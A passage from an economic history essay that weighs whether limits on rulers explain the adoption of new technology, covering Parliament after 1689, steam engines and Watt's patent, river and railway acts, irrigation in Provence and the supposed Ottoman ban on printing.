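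Pincus and Robinson go further and doubt that new legal limits explain much. A law from the reign of Edward III already called for yearly parliaments, and Parliament had abolished the Crown's special courts in 1641. Cox replies that the Bill of Rights did contain a new limit, a ban on collecting a tax for longer than Parliament had granted it. In the view of Pincus and Robinson, the change was in who made policy. After 1689 Parliament met every year, its sessions lasted almost twice as long as before, and the Whigs used it to help manufacturers. They abolished the hearth tax, which fell heavily on manufacturing, and founded a bank that was meant to lend to industry as well as to the government. Politics did not become calm or predictable either, with several failed rebellions between 1692 and 1722 and a civil war in 1715.

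If they are right, limits on a ruler help industry when the people who impose them want industry. The nobles of Poland-Lithuania restrained their king at least as tightly but had no comparable interest in factories.

### From government loans to steam engines

Most of the money the government borrowed in the 1690s paid for war with France. It didn't pay for mines or workshops, and it may have drawn savings away from them. In *Debt into Growth*, Jaume Ventura and Hans-Joachim Voth argue that the debt indirectly sped up industrial growth, because as it grew, investment in agriculture fell and profits in the new industries rose. The rich nobility did not lend to those industries or invest in them. This mechanism is real, but it depends on the size of the debt, and a king who borrowed as much without a parliament would have had the same effect.

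The economic historian Robert Allen makes the general objection in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009). Pincus and Robinson quote his remark that it was a long way from a tax on beer to James Watt's improved steam engine. Allen argues instead that labour in Britain was expensive and coal was cheap, so it was profitable to invent machines that burned coal to save labour.

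A simple example shows why prices might matter more than interest rates. Suppose a mine pays £900 a year for horses and drivers to pump out water. An engine would cost £1,500 to build and £50 a year to maintain, and would burn 2,000 tons of coal a year. At 10% interest, the engine is cheaper than the horses if coal costs less than 7 shillings a ton. Halving the interest rate raises that limit by only ninepence. With interest still at 10%, the limit drops to 4 shillings if lower wages cut the cost of the horses and drivers to £600, and rises to 21 shillings if a better engine does the same work with a third of the coal.

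A yearly risk of seizure works like extra interest, so it wouldn't change the decision much either. The mine tied up far more money than its pump, so safe property may have mattered more there. Coal at an English pithead was often cheap enough to run even a wasteful engine, but in much of Europe it was not. The labour half of Allen's argument is less secure. Judy Stephenson, who studied the accounts of London building contractors, argues that their workers earned 20 to 30% less than the usual wage figures.

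Joel Mokyr, another economic historian, puts more emphasis on what people knew. In *The Enlightened Economy* (2009) he argues that Britain benefited from a European culture in which scholars and craftsmen shared useful knowledge, and from an unusually large supply of skilled mechanics. Newcomen's engine fits this argument well. Cold water condensed the steam in a cylinder, which let the weight of the atmosphere push the piston down. Experimenters in Italy, Germany and France had already discovered that air has weight and learned what a vacuum could do. The idea did not depend on the English constitution, though good metalworkers were necessary to build a working engine.

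Mokyr does not dismiss politics. As Mokyr and Nye point out, Mancur Olson credited the civil wars and the revolution of 1688–89 with creating the strong national government that, in his theory, weakens local interest groups. This is a more plausible explanation for the early use of machines than cheap loans, because it concerns whether anyone could ban the machines. Olson also credits the settlement with strengthening the government, whereas North and Weingast stress that it bound the king.

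Newcomen's engine reached the Continent quickly. An English engineer, Isaac Potter, built one at a mine in Habsburg Hungary in 1722, ten years after the engine at Dudley, and others were at work near Liège and in Vienna at about the same time. By 1726, one was pumping water from the Seine at Passy, outside Paris. These lags were far shorter than the 42-year average that Comin and Mestieri found across many technologies. Sweden, where the estates had recently taken most of the king's power, got its first engine in 1728, and it soon failed.

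Absolute rulers evidently did not keep the engine out, but it spread much more widely in Britain. Britain had about a hundred engines by 1733 and, by Allen's estimates, about 2,500 in 1800, compared with perhaps 100 in what is now Belgium and 70 in France. Belgium was not independent and had about a tenth of France's population, but it had the largest coal industry on the Continent. This pattern fits an explanation based on coal better than one based on parliaments.

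### Watt's patent

The clearest direct link between Parliament and the steam engine is a 1775 act that extended James Watt's patent to 1800. Watt, a Scottish instrument maker, had found that a Newcomen engine wasted most of its heat by cooling the cylinder at every stroke. He condensed the steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder could stay hot, and cut coal use by roughly two-thirds compared with an ordinary engine. His original patent, granted in 1769, ran for fourteen years. His first backer went bankrupt, and by 1775 the new one, the Birmingham manufacturer Matthew Boulton, had eight years left to earn back a large investment.

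At 5% interest, a royalty of £1,000 a year has a present value of about £6,500 if it lasts eight years and £14,100 if it lasts twenty-five. If royalties start only after five years, once sales have built up, those values fall to £2,100 and £9,800. The extension could therefore make the patent more than four times as valuable, so Boulton had good reason to insist on it. But an absolute ruler could make a similar promise, as the French Crown did when it offered Watt exclusive rights in 1778.

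Boulton and Watt charged their customers a third of what the customers saved on coal. They also used the patent against rivals such as Jonathan Hornblower, whose engine passed steam through two cylinders in turn but needed a condenser. Parliament declined to extend Hornblower's patent in 1792, and in 1799 the courts upheld Watt's. Cornish mine owners, who had to bring in coal by sea and therefore paid high royalties, resented the act and once threatened to petition for its repeal, but it stayed in force for the full term.

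Michele Boldrin and David Levine argue in *Against Intellectual Monopoly* (2008) that Watt's patent held steam power back. By their figures, Britain added about 750 horsepower of steam engines a year while the patent was in force and more than 4,000 a year over the next thirty years. Fuel efficiency changed little before 1800, then rose about fivefold between 1810 and 1835. George Selgin and John Turner disagree in *Strong Steam, Weak Patents* (2011). They doubt that the patent kept others from developing high-pressure steam, the great advance after 1800, because high-pressure steam can drive an engine without a condenser. Engineers had other reasons to wait, above all the danger that boilers would explode.

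The horsepower figures are weak evidence, because cotton mills and ironworks were growing fast and would have bought more engines after 1800 anyway. The fuel records are better evidence, since many come from the same Cornish mines. But steady gains in fuel efficiency there began only around 1811, more than a decade after the patent expired, when the mines started publishing monthly reports on each engine's performance. Hornblower's case is stronger evidence that the patent did harm, because he had a working design and the law stopped him from selling it. The extension probably helped in the late 1770s, when only Boulton was willing to pay for Watt's engine, and did more harm in the 1790s, when other engineers were ready to improve it.

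## Did Parliament speed up better roads, rivers and railways, or help opponents block them?

Deepening a river or charging tolls on a road required legal permission, unlike putting up a steam engine. In England that meant a grant from the king or an act of Parliament. Clerks kept records of both, so historians can count how many projects people proposed and how many they finished. England improved far more miles of road and river after 1689 than under the Stuarts. But Parliament refused many projects several times before allowing them, often because someone nearby stood to lose.

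### Rivers that changed hands

Before the canals, improving transport mostly meant dredging rivers and repairing main roads. Private investors and town governments, known as undertakers, paid for the work and hoped to recover the cost from tolls. Highways and tidal rivers belonged to the Crown, so the king could issue patents granting the right to improve them. Parliament could grant much the same right by act. Under the Stuarts, neither kind of grant was secure, because the Crown and Parliament each tended to cancel rights the other had granted.

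The economic historian Dan Bogart (2010), in *Did the Glorious Revolution Contribute to the Transport Revolution?*, describes what happened to the "undertakers" who took on river improvements. William Sandys got a patent from Charles I in 1636 and spent more than £40,000 on the Warwickshire Avon. Parliament expelled him as a monopolist, and he went into exile because he supported the king. The river passed to his creditor William Say, who signed Charles's death warrant. After the monarchy returned in 1660, the Crown took Say's property and gave the river to the new king's brother. Sandys had raised money for the restoration and begged for his river back, but an act of 1662 gave it to Lord Windsor.

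Investors whose rights came from Parliament lost them too. James Pitson and his partners spent £15,000 making the River Wey in Surrey navigable under an act of 1651, but the settlement of 1660–61 cancelled every act that had lacked a king's assent, including theirs.

Charles I also changed the terms of improvement projects in peacetime. He banned tolls on more than half of Henry Lambe's route along the River Lark after local mill owners complained. He decided to revoke the Earl of Bedford's charter to drain the Fens after the earl sided with the opposition in Parliament. But Parliament could be just as high-handed. In 1624 it removed three counties' commissioners from control of the Thames and left Oxford's commissioners in charge.

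By Bogart's count, a third of the river undertakers who gained rights before 1689 had them cancelled or cut back before that date. Only two (6%) of the 33 who gained rights between 1689 and 1749 did. The comparison slightly overstates the benefits of the settlement. At least three of the earlier losses came from the civil war and its aftermath, so they reflect the danger of civil war as much as the danger of kings. Bogart's list also appears to include a ruling on the Great Ouse that hardly hurt the undertaker. He had asked to raise his toll from 1 penny a ton to 1½, the local justices unexpectedly set it at 3, and the king's council cut it to 2½.

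A case from 1693 is more persuasive than the percentages. The Baldwyn family had spent over £6,000 on the River Salwarpe in Worcestershire under an act from Charles II's reign. The Commons passed a bill to give the river to two noblemen, one of whom had signed the letter inviting William of Orange to England. Sir Timothy Baldwyn told the Lords that it was dangerous to take away a right someone had bought under an act of Parliament. The family would have lost the river if the Commons had been the only chamber, but the Lords dropped the bill.

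### The jump in the 1690s

Bogart also estimated annual investment in roads and rivers. He multiplied the length of every project in the records by a typical cost per mile, about £1,340 for a river and £160 for a road. He assigned the full amount to the year of approval, even if the work took a decade. His estimates therefore track the miles approved more closely than the money spent each year.

| Period | Completed investment per year |
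|---|---|
| 1604–1688 | £3,200 |
| 1660–1688 | £5,000 |
| 1689–1749 | £18,700 |
| 1689–1749, with the five busiest years set to zero | £11,600 |

Even the harshest comparison, between the second and last rows, shows investment more than doubling.

Bogart tested nearly every year in the series to find when the level of investment shifted, without choosing a date in advance. For each year, the test measured how much better the figures fit with a shift that year than with no shift. The best fit was 1695, after accounting for interest rates, wages, population, coastal trade, bad harvests and foreign wars. The result also holds after allowing for a steady upward trend in investment. Setting the five busiest years to zero moves the date to 1705.

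If the settlement of 1689 caused the jump, the effect took six years to appear. Bogart suggests that investors were waiting to see whether the new regime would last, which is reasonable after what had happened to Sandys and Pitson. A backlog of bills also explains part of the jump, because Charles II had kept dissolving Parliament before it could pass them. Murrell found no general break around 1688 in fifty other social and economic series, so transport looks like an exception, and one that the theory of commitment predicts.

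It is less clear that safer rights were the reason. Bogart also tracks proposed projects, whether or not they were built. That series seems to shift in 1692, but the shift disappears once he allows for a steady upward trend. If fear of losing their rights had held people back, safer rights should have brought a burst of new proposals. The evidence is stronger for a burst of finished projects. People had been proposing river improvements for decades (about £750,000 of work in the 1660s alone), and in the 1690s they began to get permission.

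The argument isn't conclusive. Finishing a river project took outside lenders as well as an act, and the lenders may have become more confident. The series for proposals also counts a rejected scheme again each time its promoters resubmitted it, which inflates the totals for the years when Parliament refused most. One canal between the Severn and the Thames, proposed three times, makes up nearly 40% of the total for 1660–64. Still, the figures are consistent with a second explanation, that 1689 mattered because it produced a Parliament that could complete its business.

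### Taking land and paying for it

In Works in Progress' *The secret cause of the industrial revolution* (2026), the economic historian Kara Dimitruk and the editor Ben Southwood argue that property rights in early modern Europe held back growth because they were too strong and too scattered. Anyone with a claim to a piece of land could stop others from improving it. England was unusual in having a body, Parliament, that could override these rights.

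Suppose a canal costs 100 to dig, is worth 240, and has to cross ten villages. The land it needs is worth 1 to each village. If each village can refuse to sell and holds out for 20, the land costs 200 and nobody digs the canal. If a commission can force a sale at twice what the land is worth, the land costs 20. The investors then make a profit of 120, and every village gets more than it gave up.

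Parliament used this power in thousands of acts, which *Property Rights and Parliament in Industrializing Britain* (Bogart and Richardson, 2010) sorts into three kinds. One kind, estate acts, freed land from family settlements, which kept an estate together for future heirs and usually barred the current holder from selling it, mortgaging it or granting a long lease. At the peak, somewhere between a quarter and three-quarters of English land was under such settlements. One man inherited an estate in 1762 without the right to cut timber, and 67 years later nearly all the old trees had rotted. An estate act could lift such a ban. In 1695 the Duke of Bedford's family obtained an estate act to raise money for a dock at Rotherhithe, on the Thames, which was complete by 1700. Dimitruk and Southwood count 3,233 estate acts between 1689 and 1830.

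Enclosure acts broke up shared fields in which farmers worked scattered strips. A farmer in these fields could not easily sow clover or turnips in the fallow year, because his neighbours' animals would eat them. A commission appointed under each act surveyed the village, heard everyone's claims and gave each owner a single block of land. Parliament lowered the share of landowners who had to agree to an enclosure from all of them to 90% in the 1740s, 80% in the 1750s and 75% later in the century.

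Parishes had traditionally repaired roads with unpaid local labour, and had little reason to do it well for travellers passing through. Parliament's turnpike acts created trusts of local landowners and merchants, usually for 21 years, which could charge tolls and borrow against them. If a trust fell behind on its interest, the lenders could seize the tolls. The trustees took no profit, but better roads raised the rents on their land. In 1705 the hundred miles from London to Birmingham took 65 hours. By 1820 coaches averaged about eight miles an hour, and by 1840 Britain had some 20,000 miles of turnpike road.

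Bogart and Richardson reconcile these acts with the idea that Parliament made property safe by distinguishing between a right and the income from it. Parliament would take away someone's right to a strip of field or a riverbank, but it paid him for it, whereas Sandys had lost both his river and his £40,000. Investors could accept losing a right in return for compensation because the value of what they owned was protected.

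Parliament seems to have responded to what people wanted rather than passing acts at its own pace. Bogart and Richardson compared changes in the number of acts each year with changes in interest rates and foreign trade, which affect how much a new road or enclosure is worth. When the real interest rate fell by about five percentage points, Parliament passed roughly six more acts for transport and town services and ten more enclosure acts. Parliament wasn't simply busier in good years, because the numbers of naturalisation, marriage and government finance acts did not respond to interest rates or trade. Those acts went through similar procedures but did not change anyone's land rights.

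The test covers the years after 1700, so it can't show what changed in 1689. It also shows only that more requests brought more acts, not that every good project got one. Only landowners' consent counted. Parliament weighed support for an enclosure by the amount of land people held, so a few large owners could outvote a village of small ones. Some people who had grazed a cow on the common without a clear legal title lost the grazing and got little or no compensation. Some resistance to turnpikes also never appeared in a petition. Colliers near Bristol tore down new toll gates in 1727, and in 1735 Parliament made destroying a gate punishable by death.

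### Why rivers took fifty years

Many towns had to wait a long time for an act of Parliament. A port at the highest point boats could reach on a river earned its income by unloading them, and boats would sail past if the river became navigable for another twenty miles. Landowners near a city also worried that cheap transport would bring in food from further away and lower their rents. Adam Smith noted that, for this reason, landowners around London had petitioned Parliament against better roads into the remoter counties.

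Bogart's *Party Connections, Interest Groups and the Slow Diffusion of Infrastructure* (2018) tests whether such opponents succeeded in the early eighteenth century. Carrying goods by river cost about a third as much as by road, yet improvements took nearly fifty years to reach most rivers. According to the Economic History Society's summary of the study, *When political interests block new infrastructures* (2017), promoters often brought a bill to Parliament several times before it passed, and some bills never did.

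Bogart collected data on individual towns and their neighbours, and found that a town's river bill was more likely to pass if many towns with roads lay upstream, because they would use the river and generally supported the bill. It was less likely to pass if many harbours lay downstream. These neighbours mattered about as much as the river's change in elevation, a fair measure of how hard the engineering was.

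Political parties strengthened opponents of river bills. The majority in the Commons switched between Whigs and Tories seven times between 1690 and 1741. A town's bill to improve its river was more likely to fail when more of the MPs from downstream belonged to the majority party. River bills also did better under Whig majorities, which fits Pincus and Robinson's view that it mattered who controlled Parliament. Bogart estimates that party connections and local interests had effects similar in size to those of geography and the town's own economy.

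The changes of majority make this evidence stronger than a simple comparison of towns, because each town's geography stayed the same while its residents' influence rose and fell with elections. But the study probably misses some of the blocking, since a town that expected to lose might not have paid for lawyers or proposed a project at all. *The Politics of Development in the Aftermath of Britain's Glorious Revolution* (Bogart and Oandasan, 2013), an earlier version of the research, found that the party in power also affected which projects people proposed.

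Promoters who faced hostile members of Parliament had to wait for elections to replace those members. The majority changed often in this period, which may be why Parliament eventually approved most river improvements.

A king could have given permission faster. Parliament failed to pass a bill for the River Lark in 1629, and Charles I granted Lambe a patent for it in 1635. Lambe never finished the work, and after the king's ruling on tolls he had little reason to. Only one of the undertakers with a royal patent had completed work on his river when the civil war began. Permission from Parliament was therefore worth more, though it took longer to get. Bogart's findings of delay and of increased investment can both be right, because the delay fell mainly on towns with powerful neighbours, while the increase in investment appears in the national total.

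### Trading votes for railways

Early railways faced the same opposition. Canal owners and landowners helped to defeat the first bill for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway in 1825, after their lawyers exposed errors in the survey. The company then overcame the opposition of its main competitor, the Bridgewater Canal, by selling about a fifth of its shares to the Marquess of Stafford, who received the canal's profits. The second bill passed in 1826, after a year's delay.

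Twenty years later, many members of Parliament wanted to build a railway. Promoters registered more than 1,200 railway projects in 1845, and over 700 companies applied for an act in the sessions of 1845 and 1846. Parliament approved about half. It sent competing lines to committees of five members and barred members from judging any line in which they or their constituents had an interest.

Members could get round the rule by helping each other. If a Yorkshire member sat on the committee for a Cornish railway and a Cornish member sat on the committee for a Yorkshire one, each could approve the other's line. Esteves and Geisler Mesevage (2021), in *Private Benefits, Public Vices*, looked for such trades by identifying which members had an interest in each line and which members judged it. Companies had to submit their routes and lists of investors before Parliament assigned the committees,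 so members could not have picked their investments with a trade in mind. The assignments therefore came close to a natural experiment, giving some members but not others the chance to trade votes.

By one estimate, vote trading between members accounted for nearly a quarter of the railways Parliament approved. It also favoured worse projects, judging by market values, which ended up lower for companies whose backers could trade votes than for the rest. Investors lost the equivalent of between a third of 1% and 1% of national income. The true amount of trading was probably larger, because some members' interests are missing from the records.

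Parliament's approval of so many railways is a problem for the view that giving more people a veto slows a technology down. Each committee could have refused, and refusing might often have been the better decision. The historian Mark Casson estimates that 13,000 miles of well-planned track would have done as much good as the 20,000 or so that Britain built. Vested interests had delayed river improvements when harbour towns had more to lose than most members of Parliament had to gain. By the 1840s, most of the pressure on members came from people who wanted a railway. Members could still block a line, but whether they did depended on what they and their voters owned.

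### Provence under an absolute king

France had no parliament that could stop the king from granting the right to build a canal. Yet promoters in Provence completed few of their irrigation canals in the eighteenth century, even though summers there are dry and irrigation would have paid well. Rosenthal's *The Development of Irrigation in Provence, 1700-1860* (1990) finds that the returns were similar in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, so a lack of profit doesn't explain why the canals came late.

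The obstacle to building canals was the number of people who could block them. Many villages controlled the compulsory purchase of land within their borders, so each could refuse to let a canal through unless it was paid, as with the ten villages. Rosenthal (1990), in *The Fruits of Revolution*, a summary of his wider research, adds that the Crown had made matters worse by giving several parties the exclusive right to draw water from the same river. The courts could not resolve the overlapping claims, and lawsuits lasted for decades. Canal builders also could not commit to keeping the price of water fixed once farmers depended on them, so the problem of broken promises affected private companies as well as kings.

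Rosenthal found something similar in Normandy, where draining marshes would have been very profitable but nobody managed it between 1700 and 1789. Lords and villages both claimed the marshes. When they reached a private agreement, the judges, who earned money from lawsuits, struck it down. Successive kings promised to reform the courts but never succeeded.

The French Revolution gave the national government control of water rights and compulsory purchase, and it simplified property law. Between 1820 and 1860, new canals in Provence irrigated more than five times as much land as those built in the last century of the old monarchy. Most of Normandy's shared marshes had been drained by 1850.

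The new canals came thirty years after the Revolution, which weakens the link somewhat, though France was at war for most of the first twenty-five years. The form of government seems to have mattered less. Between 1820 and 1860 France had two constitutional monarchies, a short-lived republic and an emperor who had taken power in a coup, and all of them kept the centralised powers that the Revolution had created.

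### A weaker king and a stronger legislature

France and England are hard to compare simply by how limited their kings were. The French king had few formal limits, but villages, provinces and law courts could obstruct almost any local project. In England, the settlement of 1689 limited the king but made the state as a whole more powerful. The king could no longer approve or cancel a river project on his own, but when he, the Commons and the Lords agreed, they could override any village or landowner, and no court could strike down their acts.

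A French king could do little with his formal authority, as one attempt at tax reform shows. Peasants had to work without pay on the royal roads, and in 1776 the minister Turgot tried to replace this labour with a tax on landowners. The Paris law court that registered royal edicts refused to register this one. Louis XVI overruled the court, as he was entitled to, but he dismissed Turgot two months later and brought back the forced labour that summer. The British Parliament was made up of landowners, so it did not face this kind of opposition from them.

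Getting rid of the king was not enough either. In 1650 and 1651 England had no king and no House of Lords, so the Commons could pass bills alone, but it passed only one of the seven road and river bills that promoters brought. It sat all year, so it had time to consider them, though it was also running wars in Ireland and Scotland. Far more bills passed after 1689, even though each needed the consent of both chambers and the monarch. Parliament by then had a fixed yearly session, and by the 1720s it had a settled procedure with public notice, set fees and experienced clerks. A legislature also has to be able to overrule its own minorities. A single deputy could break up Poland-Lithuania's assembly, so it could hardly have forced an enclosure on an unwilling fifth of a village.

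Absolute rulers could also override local owners without a parliament. In Denmark, an absolute monarchy, an ordinance of 1781 let any one landholder demand that his scattered strips be exchanged for a single block. Most Danish villages enclosed their fields within about thirty years, which undercuts Dimitruk and Southwood's claim that only the English Parliament managed this before 1800. Louis XIV also took land, with compensation, for the Canal du Midi, which crossed southern France by 1681, eighty years before England had anything similar. The Crown and the province of Languedoc paid most of the cost, so the king had few private investors to reassure.

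The usual measures of constraints on rulers capture little of local opponents' power to block projects. By Henisz's method, Louis XV would score 0 and George II, who was more constrained, would score well above him. Yet a canal builder in Provence had to satisfy every village along the route, while one in Lancashire could ask Parliament to force landowners to sell.

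## Did the Ottoman sultans hold back the printing press?

A printing press was cheaper than a canal and much easier to move, so its owner had less to fear from a king who seized property. The bigger risk was that a ruler would refuse to let him print. The standard example is the Ottoman Empire, which governed the Balkans and most of the Middle East from Istanbul. Muslims there published their first printed book in 1729, almost three centuries after Johannes Gutenberg began working with movable type in Germany. The sultans may never have banned printing, though many historians and economists have blamed such a ban for the delay.

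### From Mainz to Istanbul

By 1500, European printers had produced about 30,000 titles in 15 to 20 million copies, according to Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution*. *The Müteferrika Press* (Sabev 2025) dates Istanbul's first press to 1493, when two Jewish brothers arrived with their equipment after Spain expelled its Jews. But Muslims were late to begin printing in Arabic script, which Ottoman Turkish used until 1928.

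| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1450s | Gutenberg prints books in Mainz |
| 1483 or 1485 | Sultan Bayezid II supposedly bans print on pain of death |
| 1493 | Jewish printers open a Hebrew press in Istanbul |
| 1515 | Sultan Selim I supposedly renews the ban |
| 1567 | An Armenian press opens in Istanbul |
| 1588 | Sultan Murad III protects merchants who import printed books in Arabic |
| 1627 | A Greek press opens in Istanbul |
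| 1706 | Christians in Aleppo print in Arabic script |
| 1727 | Sultan Ahmed III licenses İbrahim Müteferrika to print in Turkish |
| 1802 | The government lets printers publish books on Islam |

The Greek press lasted only a few months. Jesuit missionaries persuaded the court that the press was hostile to Islam, and the janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry, destroyed it.

Müteferrika was a Hungarian convert to Islam who worked at court. He and a partner wrote a tract on the benefits of printing and asked to publish dictionaries, histories and scientific works, but not Islamic law, theology or commentary on the Qur'an. The empire's chief jurist approved on the condition that educated men check the proofs, and the sultan appointed four scholars to do it. By Ayalon's count, Müteferrika printed sixteen titles in about 10,000 copies. Other printers in Istanbul added only eight titles by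 1800.

### A sultan who needed his scholars

Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, argue that the sultans blocked printing to protect the religious scholars who helped them collect taxes. People pay more willingly when they believe that a ruler has a right to tax them. Ottoman preachers encouraged this belief by naming the sultan in the Friday sermon, and a sixteenth-century chief jurist ruled that a tithe could lawfully take up to half the crop. The scholars owed their authority to their control of learning. A student read a text aloud to his teacher, who decided whether he understood it well enough to pass it on. Cheap printed books threatened this control because people could learn from them without a teacher.

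In the model, θ is the country's output, which equals 1 without the new technology. The share of output that the ruler can collect is proportional to e^(γθ), where γ is the technology's effect on his legitimacy. His revenue is therefore proportional to θe^(γθ). If γ is negative, revenue peaks where θ = −1/γ, and a ruler who can limit the technology will stop it there. Suppose that the best use of a technology would double output, and that the ruler collects 100 without it:

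| Effect on legitimacy (γ) | Revenue if he allows every use | Best choice | Revenue from that choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 244 | allow it | 244 |
| −0.3 | 148 | allow it | 148 |
| −0.8 | 90 | allow uses that add up to 25% to output | 102 |
| −1.2 | 60 | ban it | 100 |

The ruler loses money when the fall in his share outweighs the rise in output. If printing doubled output, he would gain unless his share fell by at least half. If it raised output by only 5%, a drop in his share from 20% to 19% would leave him worse off. This resembles Acemoglu and Robinson's model of the political loser, except that printing hurts the ruler through his allies and tax receipts instead of by raising his chance of being overthrown.

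Guns had the opposite effect. The Ottomans first encountered firearms in the 1380s, the janissaries started using them within a few decades, and most janissaries carried them by the middle of the sixteenth century. The sultan used guns to conquer new territory he could tax, and soldiers collected many of his taxes.

Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2011), in *Political Legitimacy and Technology Adoption*, ask why a conservative culture would reject one foreign invention and welcome another. Their model explains both this and why Jews and Armenians could print. Few Muslims could read Hebrew or Armenian, so those books did not threaten the scholars, and officials could enforce a ban on one script more easily than a list of forbidden titles. The change of policy in 1727 is also hard to explain by culture, and Coşgel and colleagues attribute it to the scholars' decline. A few families had taken over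 the top religious posts, corruption had damaged the scholars' reputation, and the sultan had come to rely more on provincial notables to collect taxes.

A more specific religious explanation can explain why the Ottomans accepted guns but refused printing. *Printing banned by Islam?* (Pearse 2009) quotes a letter from around 1560 in which the Habsburg envoy Ogier de Busbecq wrote that no nation was readier than the Turks to adopt useful foreign inventions, such as cannon. But he said they refused printing because they thought their scriptures would no longer be scriptures if printed, and refused public clocks because clocks would weaken the authority of the men who called the faithful to prayer. Demand could also explain the contrast, since a sultan could buy guns for his own army, whereas a printer needed customers.

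### The missing decrees

The historian Kathryn Schwartz searched for the ban for her paper *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017). She found only two surviving decrees by sultans on printing before the nineteenth century, and neither is a ban. In one, from 1588, Murad III ordered officials to stop people from seizing the books of two European merchants, who were importing printed works in Arabic, Persian and Turkish. The other is Müteferrika's licence. Blair (2023), who taught Schwartz at Harvard, describes the search.

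Schwartz traced the story of the ban to a 1584 book by André Thevet, a French priest who had travelled in the Near East but knew no Arabic. Thevet wrote, without giving evidence, that Bayezid II had forbidden the Turks to use printed books in 1483, on pain of death, and that Selim I had confirmed the order in 1515. In later versions the date is often 1485 and the crime is printing itself. An official at the French royal library cited manuscript notes for the 1515 order, but nobody has found the notes, and Schwartz suspects that they came from Thevet too. Blair and Zeghal (2025), in *Kathryn Schwartz, Book Historian of the Modern Middle East*, explain that the story lasted because it suited both Europeans who thought the East inferior and Egyptian nationalists who dated a new era from the arrival of printing in the nineteenth century.

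The missing decrees are not strong evidence against a ban by themselves, because the Ottoman archives hold no edicts from before 1553. There are stronger reasons to doubt Thevet's story. He wrote a century after the supposed ban, and a Hebrew press opened in the capital only ten years after the ban. Murad's decree also protected people who sold printed books, which is hard to reconcile with a death penalty for using them.

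There is better evidence for an informal restriction. Sabev cites two European travellers who reported that Istanbul's Jewish printers could not use Arabic type. In 1634 a Jewish book collector who hoped to publish in three languages planned to set the Arabic in Hebrew letters, "because the Turks do not want it" in Arabic type. Luigi Ferdinando Marsigli, an Italian count who had lived among the janissaries as a prisoner, denied that there was a ban, but even he said the Turks had told Christians and Jews who wanted to introduce printing that it would ruin the copyists. Pearse concludes that there was a ban in practice.

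The sultans do seem to have held back Jews and Christians who wanted to print for Muslim readers, at least in Istanbul, but it is less clear that anyone was stopping Muslims. Ayalon knows of only a handful of Muslim writers who mentioned printing before the eighteenth century. Two of them were Ottomans, and neither recommended adopting it. The licence of 1727 promised that printing would be "unveiled like a bride" and never hidden again, which Coşgel and colleagues take as a sign that the sultan was lifting a restriction. But Müteferrika had good reason to want a grand document. He reproduced the licence in his first book, and Schwartz thinks he did so to promote his press.

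The state may even have been printing in Arabic script before then. *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (2025) presents tax receipts from the 1690s printed from carved blocks. Forgers may have made them, or the government may have ordered them for its tax reform of 1691. If the government ordered them, it was willing to use print when print helped it collect taxes, as a ruler in the model would.

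### Would anyone have bought the books?

Foreign printers had tried to sell to Muslims long before 1727. In the 1590s the Medici press in Rome published Arabic editions of Avicenna's medical textbook, a commentary on Euclid and a work of geography. An eighteenth-century inventory in Florence still listed 810, 1,967 and 1,129 unsold copies of them, according to Sabev. In Istanbul in the early 1670s, the French scholar Antoine Galland met a bookseller who had long failed to sell the printed Avicenna but sold handwritten copies at a far higher price.

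These books are an imperfect test, because they were hard to distribute and European printers made many mistakes in Arabic. The slow progress after 1727 is better evidence. Müteferrika had the sultan's licence, the chief jurist's approval and a working press, yet hardly anyone followed his example for decades. His licence excluded religious books, which might have sold best. But if permission had been the only obstacle, lifting most of the restrictions should have produced more than 24 titles in over seventy years.

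Copying by hand also worked better than most accounts of Ottoman backwardness suggest. Shafir's *The Order and Disorder of Communication* describes a Damascus scholar who wrote at least 280 works in the late seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries, most of them short pamphlets. Copyists spread his writings across the empire, including to a reader near Sofia. A copyist can make a single book when a customer orders it, whereas a printer has to pay for hundreds of copies before knowing whether they will sell. The pamphlets Shafir describes are also a problem for the legitimacy model, because they already let half-educated people join religious disputes. Keeping out the press could therefore only partly protect the scholars' control of knowledge.

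Arabic type increased the printer's financial risk. Arabic letters join together and change shape with their position in a word, so a printer needs many more pieces of type. Carmelite missionaries took 349 different pieces to Isfahan, in Iran, in about 1629, but they seem never to have printed a book in Arabic script with them. Suppose a copyist charges 10 for a book, while a printer pays 1,500 to set it and 4 for each copy. The printer is cheaper once he sells more than 250 copies. If Arabic type doubles the setting cost, he has to sell more than 500. Müteferrika printed about 600 copies of each title on average, so at these invented prices he would have had little margin for unsold copies. Italian printers had overcome the technical problems by the early sixteenth century, as Coşgel and colleagues point out, but the Medici stock suggests that doing so was not always profitable.

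The copyists are a less convincing obstacle. Marsigli reported that Istanbul had more than 80,000 of them, but Ayalon rejects this figure because it would mean that about one working man in three made books. The copyists may not have had a guild either. Many of the supposed opponents of printing also later worked in it. *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran, 2023) shows that senior judges revived Müteferrika's press after his death, and that scholars and calligraphers were essential to the state press of the early nineteenth century, though by then they could see that printing would not put them out of work.

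Schwartz objects to asking why the Ottomans were late, because the question treats Europe's experience as normal. Ayalon thinks comparing the two is fair if historians do it carefully, and I agree. But a careful comparison has to include other Muslim countries. In Iran, where the sultan had no power, printing for Muslims in Arabic type began only in 1817 or 1818. An Ottoman ban can't explain that delay, but the script and manuscript trade that Iran shared with the Ottomans might.

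### The model without a ban

Without a ban, the model has much less to explain. In their 2011 paper, Coşgel and colleagues accept that the edict may not be authentic, but argue that the absence of printed books shows there was a ban. This is circular, because weak demand would also leave no printed books. The model can still help explain why officials discouraged Arabic type. If few people wanted printed books, the sultan gained little tax by allowing them, so even a slight risk to his legitimacy was a reason to refuse. But if demand was that weak, his refusal may not have delayed printing by much.

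The model better explains the rules after 1727, which allowed dictionaries and histories but not theology. They match the third row of the table, where the ruler permits the uses that don't harm him. But the sultan waited for the chief jurist's approval, which suggests that the scholars' support still mattered more than Coşgel and colleagues' account of their decline implies.

The case is also a poor example of how unlimited power affects technology. The sultan would score 0 on Henisz's index, and he appointed the chief jurist himself. Yet in the model he blocks printing because he depends on the scholars to collect his taxes. If he could collect them without the scholars, he would license the press sooner.

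### Licensed presses in Europe

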